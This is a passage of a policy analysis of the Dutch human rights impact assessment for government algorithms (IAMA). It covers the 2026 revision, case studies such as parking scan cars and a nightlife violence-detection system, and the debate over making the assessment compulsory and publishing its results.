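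The point is fair, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that the forms were poorly completed. The evaluators read the documents themselves but knew the discussions only from interviews with organisations that had taken part voluntarily. They describe conversations in which participants made a careful assessment from several perspectives. The interviews support the claim that people talked much more than before, but they do not show that the assessment was careful. The interviewees' own account of Part 4, in which the organisation's interests soon dominated, suggests that it often was not. A citizen who wants to know why a government body used an algorithm on them can also, at best, read only the document.

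### What changed in February 2026

Gerards and colleagues released the new version in mid-February 2026, after the evaluators had finished their draft, so the evaluation did not test it. Where the new version matches the evaluation's recommendations, the changes may have come more from the pilots and other user feedback than from the evaluation. The table compares the new version with the main recommendations. Straatman and colleagues recommended a pre-scan and alignment with Article 27 in 2024, and Blijden and colleagues repeated both.

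| Recommendation | In the new version? |
|---|---|
| Meet the requirements of Article 27 | Yes, according to its developers; icons mark the relevant questions |
| Explain how the IAMA and the DPIA fit together | Yes |
| Shift the focus to Part 4 | Partly: 16 questions instead of 7 |
| Put the citizen's perspective first | Partly |
| Define bias | Partly: an explanation with examples |
| Provide guidelines and model answers | Partly: worked examples, but no guidelines for fields such as fraud or education |
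| Shorten the questionnaire | No: 68 questions instead of 57, though teams can skip some |
| Ask about input and output data separately | No |
| Replace the PDF form with a more flexible format | No |
| Add a pre-scan | No |

The new version's questionnaire has 52 pages instead of 95, but the separate guidance adds at least 47. Teams can skip the questions for self-learning algorithms if people wrote their algorithm's rules, and they can skip the questions for rules written by people if their algorithm is self-learning. They can also skip nine questions of Part 4 if specific legislation or case law settles whether the interference is justified. Counted this way, a team with one kind of algorithm answers 55 to 65 questions and then completes three closing tasks. Part 2 shrank from 23 questions to 18, but Part 3 grew from 19 to 25, although Blijden and colleagues wanted to remove overlapping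 questions from both parts.

Some changes address specific failures. Teams now describe responsibilities separately for development, use and maintenance, which should make it harder to forget what happens after completion. The legal question is also clearer. An algorithm that serves only internal processes and has no direct impact on people needs no legal basis. For other algorithms, the team looks for a law that describes the task in which the body uses the algorithm. This is easier to answer than the 2021 question about the legal basis for the algorithm itself, but the requirement may also be easier to meet, since a law can assign a task without anyone having considered algorithms.

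The necessity test now consists of four questions, on alternatives, adjustments, remaining risks and whether using the algorithm is still reasonable. If it is not, the team must stop and go "back to the drawing board". This improves on the weakest point of the old Part 4. However, these questions are among the nine that a team may skip if a lawyer decides that existing law has settled the matter.

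The required roles changed too. A project leader, a data scientist and a lawyer must now take part, and Gerards and colleagues reduced the list of suggested roles from sixteen to nine. They want at least two people who understand the technology, so that the team does not rely on one person's judgement. They also consider it essential that Part 4 involves a lawyer who can research fundamental rights. But the same guidance allows a privacy officer or data protection officer to fill the legal role. Many organisations will presumably do this because they already employ such an officer, and it would leave them with the same gap in expertise that the evaluators found.

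The team now completes Parts 1 to 3 and lists the rights at stake before pausing the IAMA to carry out a DPIA, if one is necessary. It reuses its IAMA answers in the DPIA, then adds the DPIA's main results to the IAMA. It may refer to other documents instead of copying from them, but only if readers of the IAMA can consult those documents.

The explanation of bias is more useful than the old one. Gerards and colleagues describe how bias can enter through a stand-in measure. For example, an organisation that predicts incapacity for work from career breaks will give women higher scores because they take longer leave when they have children. Yet the questions about a self-learning algorithm's training data do not mention bias by name, only whether the data are representative. The guidance also confusingly labels a paid fine that the algorithm counts as unpaid a false positive in a table and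 a false negative in the text below it.

Citizens feature more in Part 3, where the team now lists the groups affected, the risks to them, and whether they can have a say or opt out. Two cross-references are swapped, so the question on risks refers back to the public values the algorithm serves. Participation by citizens and interest groups remains optional. The final balancing has moved from Part 4 to a new closing section, where the team weighs fundamental rights together with other interests, including the organisation's own costs. Any real decision involves costs, but the evaluators had warned that teams already leaned towards the benefits for the organisation, and weighing everything together could reinforce that tendency.

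Generative AI now has its own guidance. Gerards and colleagues admit that the IAMA can be hard to carry out for such systems, because an outside supplier has usually trained the model and the user cannot tell what data the supplier used or what biases the model has. They advise teams to define concrete uses with clear aims, request the supplier's documentation and look for bias in the output. This advice is sensible, but it means that much of the work becomes testing, which a team cannot do in a meeting.

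When the new version came out, Digital Government reported that the ministry planned to ask government organisations how it could best support the introduction. On 10 July 2026 the government sent the evaluation to parliament with DG Digitaliseringsbeleid Samenleving en Overheid's *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering* (2026), a letter on digital policy. In the letter, the government acknowledges that the assessments vary widely in depth and says the evaluation offers concrete ideas for improvement. Organisations do not have to revise IAMAs completed with the 2021 version, so a page of keywords may remain the only record of how a team assessed an algorithm that is still in use.

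## Did the assessments change decisions, and should they be compulsory?

There is little published evidence that the IAMA has led organisations to change or drop harmful algorithms. Such changes would make poorly completed forms matter less. In their booklet, van den Berg and van Berkel describe three cases besides the address-quality programme, but they report an IAMA being carried out in only one of them.

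### What happened in the published cases

The case with an IAMA concerns parking. Since about 2020, several municipalities have used scan cars, which carry a 360-degree camera and record the number plates of parked vehicles. Software compares each plate with payment and permit records. It deletes the data if the parked car has a right to be there; otherwise, an employee reviews the case and decides whether to issue a fine.

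One of these municipalities carried out an IAMA, which led to several safeguards, according to van den Berg and van Berkel. The ones they describe concern privacy. The municipality carried out a DPIA, and it cannot link a scanned plate to a person. This is the clearest published link between an IAMA and a change in practice, but it is weak because the municipality may have had to do a DPIA anyway, and the booklet does not describe the system before the IAMA.

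The more serious problem is unequal treatment. A scan car cannot recognise a disabled parking permit behind a windscreen, so permit holders regularly get fines they do not owe. Municipalities tried to solve this with a digital permit tied to a number plate, but the holder has to register it again when visiting another municipality. The family of a disabled child with several carers has to keep switching the permit between cars during the day. Scan cars also misread plates. A woman in the east of the country kept getting fines from a city she had never visited, because a dent in another car's plate made it look like hers.

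These errors show that checks by employees do not always catch the mistakes they are supposed to catch. They do not prove that the municipality's IAMA failed, because the booklet does not attribute them to the municipality that did the assessment.

In the second case, the province of South Holland uses a model to calculate the noise at homes along provincial roads every year. If the average threatens to exceed the limit, the province has to act, for instance by building a noise barrier. Residents consider this unfair because the average can stay within the limit even if the noise is sometimes unbearable. The province wants to do more than the national rules require, and traffic enforcement is one option. Van den Berg and van Berkel call this a political choice and mention no IAMA. South Holland did take part in the pilots with a case in spatial planning, possibly this one, but there is no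 evidence that the sessions prompted the choice. The province also has to keep using the model, so the change is in the policy around it.

The third case ended with a municipality abandoning its system. From March 2022 to March 2024, the municipality used AI to scan camera images of its nightlife area frame by frame for violent movements and alert enforcement staff. The system raised so many false alarms that the enforcement staff took it less and less seriously, and tips from security guards and bar staff were right more often. The supplier still considered the system accurate because it classified the great majority of frames correctly.

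An example with invented numbers shows how both sides could be right. Suppose the cameras record a million frames, 100 of which show violence, and each flagged frame counts as one alarm.

| Invented example | Violence | No violence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| No alarm | 10 | 998,910 | 998,920 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The system is right on 999,000 frames, or 99.9%, and it finds 90% of the violent ones. Yet eleven out of twelve alarms are false (990 of 1,080). Because violence is so rare, a system that never raised an alarm would be right on 99.99% of frames. For staff who have to run to every alarm, the share of alarms that are real matters much more than the share of frames it classifies correctly.

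The IAMA includes questions about this, and a team that had answered them with realistic figures might have stopped earlier or never started. But van den Berg and van Berkel do not credit an IAMA with the decision to stop. They report that the municipality stopped after using the system for a while, and experience with the false alarms is the obvious reason.

### Evidence from the pilots and the evaluation

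Blijden and colleagues planned to ask in their interviews for the 2026 evaluation whether an organisation had ever carried out an IAMA and then concluded that it could not use the algorithm, but they do not report any answers. This does not mean that no organisation had reached that conclusion, because details of a cancelled project could have identified an organisation that had been promised anonymity. They could still have reported a count, which would hardly have identified anyone. The evaluation also checked whether each of the ten IAMAs recorded follow-up steps, but does not report the result.

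The pilots offer slightly more evidence. One participant told the facilitators that the IAMA had revealed issues the organisation needed to act on, some of them outside the project. Teams that ran out of time wrote down actions for later. Straatman and colleagues do not say how the reviews prompted by ethical objections ended, and they do not report that any participant stopped or changed an algorithm.

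Timing is one likely reason. Nearly all the algorithms in the pilots already existed, so teams could only check whether they had dealt with the risks, and they spent time on questions the developers had answered weeks or months earlier. Blijden and colleagues conclude that an IAMA has more impact during development, when more can still change.

If a team does an IAMA early, however, it cannot report an error rate because the system has not been built. It would make sense to complete Part 1 before the organisation builds or buys anything, and return to the accuracy and the effect on rights when there is a version to test. Straatman and colleagues similarly advise organisations to keep updating the document as the project progresses. Late assessments are still worth doing, since the violence-detection case shows that a municipality can drop a system after two years.

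A second reason is that the result may not reach anyone who has to decide. Some pilot organisations had not settled who would receive the completed IAMA. Straatman and colleagues advise them to agree beforehand who orders it, who owns it, and whether it will inform a decision to go ahead and, if so, who makes that decision. Two years later, Blijden and colleagues also found that not everyone knew who the document was for, and that organisations had not always made it part of their decision procedures. Several were working on a standard process.

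Even with a procedure, the organisation itself decides when an answer is good enough and whether the algorithm violates a human right, which some interviewees felt made the exercise arbitrary. A project leader who wants to continue therefore has considerable freedom to reach a favourable conclusion. This would be harder if a director had to sign a reasoned decision or an outside reader could object.

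### How do organisations choose which algorithms to assess?

An IAMA can influence a decision only if someone starts the assessment. Most organisations in the 2026 evaluation had no clear criterion for when to start one and decided case by case, which seemed random to them. In the pilots, some organisations were unsure whether their technology was an algorithm. Others wrongly thought the IAMA was only for high-risk AI as defined in the EU AI Act.

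Many also could not tell in advance whether an algorithm affected fundamental rights, which is partly what the IAMA is meant to determine. One pilot participant suggested doing Part 4 first and stopping if no right was at stake. Straatman and colleagues reject this because the parts depend on each other. It is hard to see whom an algorithm may harm without first knowing what data it uses and what decisions follow from it.

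The national government had similar difficulties. In a debate on 15 February 2023, Van Baarle, a member of the lower house for the party DENK, repeatedly asked exactly how a high-risk algorithm was defined and how many were in use. Alexandra van Huffelen, then state secretary for digitalisation, referred to the draft AI Act and acknowledged that the government did not yet have a complete count (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een commissiedebat*, 2023).

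All participants in the pilots saw a need for a pre-scan, a short test that shows whether a full IAMA is necessary. They valued the process but considered it impossible to repeat for every algorithm that might be high-risk. One organisation planned to assess all its algorithms first and then develop a decision tree, perhaps with other municipalities. Another suggested adding a few questions to the short tests it already used for privacy and information security. Blijden and colleagues report good experiences with the pre-scan for DPIAs, and some organisations have already written their own questions for the IAMA.

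The evaluators want the pre-scan to consider the type of algorithm and its stage of development, and to point to other methods when an IAMA is unnecessary. For example, they say a full IAMA may add little for simple decision rules laid down in a law if the legislature has already weighed the effect on fundamental rights extensively.

This is reasonable, but simple rules can have unexpected effects. In the 2023 debate, the MP Rahimi gave the example of a speeding fine, which seems straightforward unless the driver is rushing his pregnant wife to hospital. Van den Berg and van Berkel warn that some cases look harmless at first, and their problems become clear only during or after an IAMA. A municipality might well have passed the scan car in a quick test, because the scan car checks every vehicle in the same way. In a good pre-scan, the team would therefore ask who could suffer from an error,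 and would have to do a full IAMA if it did not know.

### The dispute over an obligation

The childcare benefits scandal is an argument for the binding test that Amnesty International called for in 2021. An organisation that does not see the harm its algorithm does, or prefers not to look, is unlikely to volunteer for an assessment. The pilots support this argument, because only volunteers took part.

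In *Motie van de leden Bouchallikh en Dekker-Abdulaziz* (2022), two members of parliament asked the government to make the assessment compulsory before anyone uses an algorithm to evaluate people or make decisions about them, and to require publication where possible. The lower house adopted the motion on 5 April 2022, according to *Netherlands sets precedent for human rights safeguards in use of AI* (2022) by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL). ECNL welcomed the motion and argued that the duty should apply whether or not an algorithm counts as high-risk, because even a small risk of error is too high when the decision is about a person.

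A motion is a request to the government and does not change the law. Ten months later, in the debate of February 2023, Bouchallikh complained that nobody had yet carried out a single test. Van Huffelen replied that there had been many, for example at the tax authority, the national fine-collection agency, municipalities and provinces, but that the Algorithm Register did not yet show them all. Van Baarle objected that she kept talking about encouraging organisations when she should oblige them. Van Huffelen promised to include the IAMA in a framework for government algorithms, ahead of the AI Act.

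Later in 2023 the house adopted another motion. Blijden and colleagues describe it as a request to make registration and an IAMA compulsory for all high-risk algorithms in national government, whereas Straatman and colleagues mention only the publication of results in the register. The cabinet answered that all new high-risk AI and algorithms developed by the government must undergo a human rights assessment. It thought it desirable to repeat the assessment, and said organisations could publish the results.

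| Proposal or rule | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Motion of April 2022 | Algorithms used to evaluate people or make decisions about them | Request to the government |
| Motion of 2023 | High-risk algorithms in national government | Request to the government |
| Cabinet position | New high-risk AI and algorithms that the government develops | Policy |
| Article 27 of the AI Act | High-risk AI used by public bodies and private providers of public services | EU law, from 2 December 2027 |

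The cabinet's position is much narrower than the first motion. It leaves out existing algorithms and calls for a human rights assessment, but not the IAMA in particular. The cabinet planned to include the assessment in the Algorithm Framework, an overview of standards and recommended tools. This is why Straatman and colleagues could write in June 2024, after two motions and a cabinet promise, that organisations were not required to do an IAMA.

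The EU duty under Article 27, which now starts in December 2027, covers only AI. An algorithm that follows rules written by people can fall outside the duty even if it affects thousands of citizens, so a Dutch obligation for all high-impact algorithms would cover more systems. Article 27 also does not prescribe the IAMA. The European AI Office is developing its own template, and the IAMA's future role will depend partly on how compatible the two are.

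The Dutch bill that Van Huffelen discussed in 2023, then at an early stage of consultation, would have left this gap open. It was meant to amend the General Administrative Law Act to make clear when an algorithm had contributed to a government decision. This would help citizens object afterwards, but it would not require anyone to assess the algorithm beforehand.

### Would an obligation help?

The main objection is that people would treat a compulsory IAMA as a box to tick. Some organisations already require one internally before they use certain algorithms, and Straatman and colleagues fear that this will lead staff to write whatever gets the project approved. In the 2023 debate, the MP Kathmann similarly said that registers, supervisors and human rights tests in general cannot replace a continuing ethical discussion.

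The worry about careless answers is justified, but voluntary use has not prevented them either, as the six weak IAMAs in the 2026 evaluation show. One pilot participant expected the IAMA to change organisations as privacy law had, since nobody used to think about privacy either. An obligation to do an IAMA could have that effect only if organisations had the kind of expertise and guidance they already have for privacy.

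A more practical objection is that some government bodies lack the staff, expertise or internal support to complete an IAMA successfully, as Straatman and colleagues conclude. A small municipality required to assess every algorithm would probably assess them all badly. Organisations in the 2026 evaluation also found the IAMA too heavy for some simple algorithms. These are good reasons to limit the duty and to let municipalities that use the same algorithm share part of the work, an option the facilitators recommend exploring. They are weaker reasons to exempt a risky algorithm, because an organisation that cannot find the time to assess it may not be able to supervise it properly either.

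An obligation limited to high-risk algorithms, with a careful pre-scan, therefore seems better than letting each organisation choose. It should cover existing algorithms after a transition period, or it will miss systems like the one behind the benefits scandal. It should also require a named official to decide what happens with the result. Otherwise government bodies could comply fully without the assessments affecting any decisions. Outside control was limited in 2023, when Van Huffelen confirmed that the data protection authority did not have to approve an algorithm before a government body used it.

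### Can the public see the results?

Publication would provide another check. ECNL wants the findings on impact always to be public, while allowing for confidentiality. The 2022 motion asks for publication only "where possible", and the cabinet leaves it optional. In 2023, Van Huffelen promised the upper house that human rights tests of AI would be carried out, repeated and published.

The Algorithm Register has been a poor guide to how many IAMAs exist, because many algorithms have been missing from it. In 2023, Van Huffelen wanted national government to complete its entries by the end of that year. By the debate of 20 February 2025, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid*, the target was the end of 2025. The MP Ergin said in the debate that only 4% of algorithms were in the register, and the state secretary, Szabó, did not dispute the figure.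 Even when an entry mentions an IAMA, it may not include the answers.

Organisations have some good reasons not to publish the whole document. It may contain confidential information or jargon, and a team may write less frankly about a weakness if it expects a journalist to read the answer. Some pilot organisations wanted to use the IAMA to account for their algorithms in the register, but found it too time-consuming and asked for a shorter version. Organisations could publish a summary of which rights the algorithm affects, how often it is wrong, what alternatives the team considered and what the organisation decided. Holders of disabled parking permits could then learn whether the municipality knew about the wrongful fines from scan cars and what it intended to do about them.
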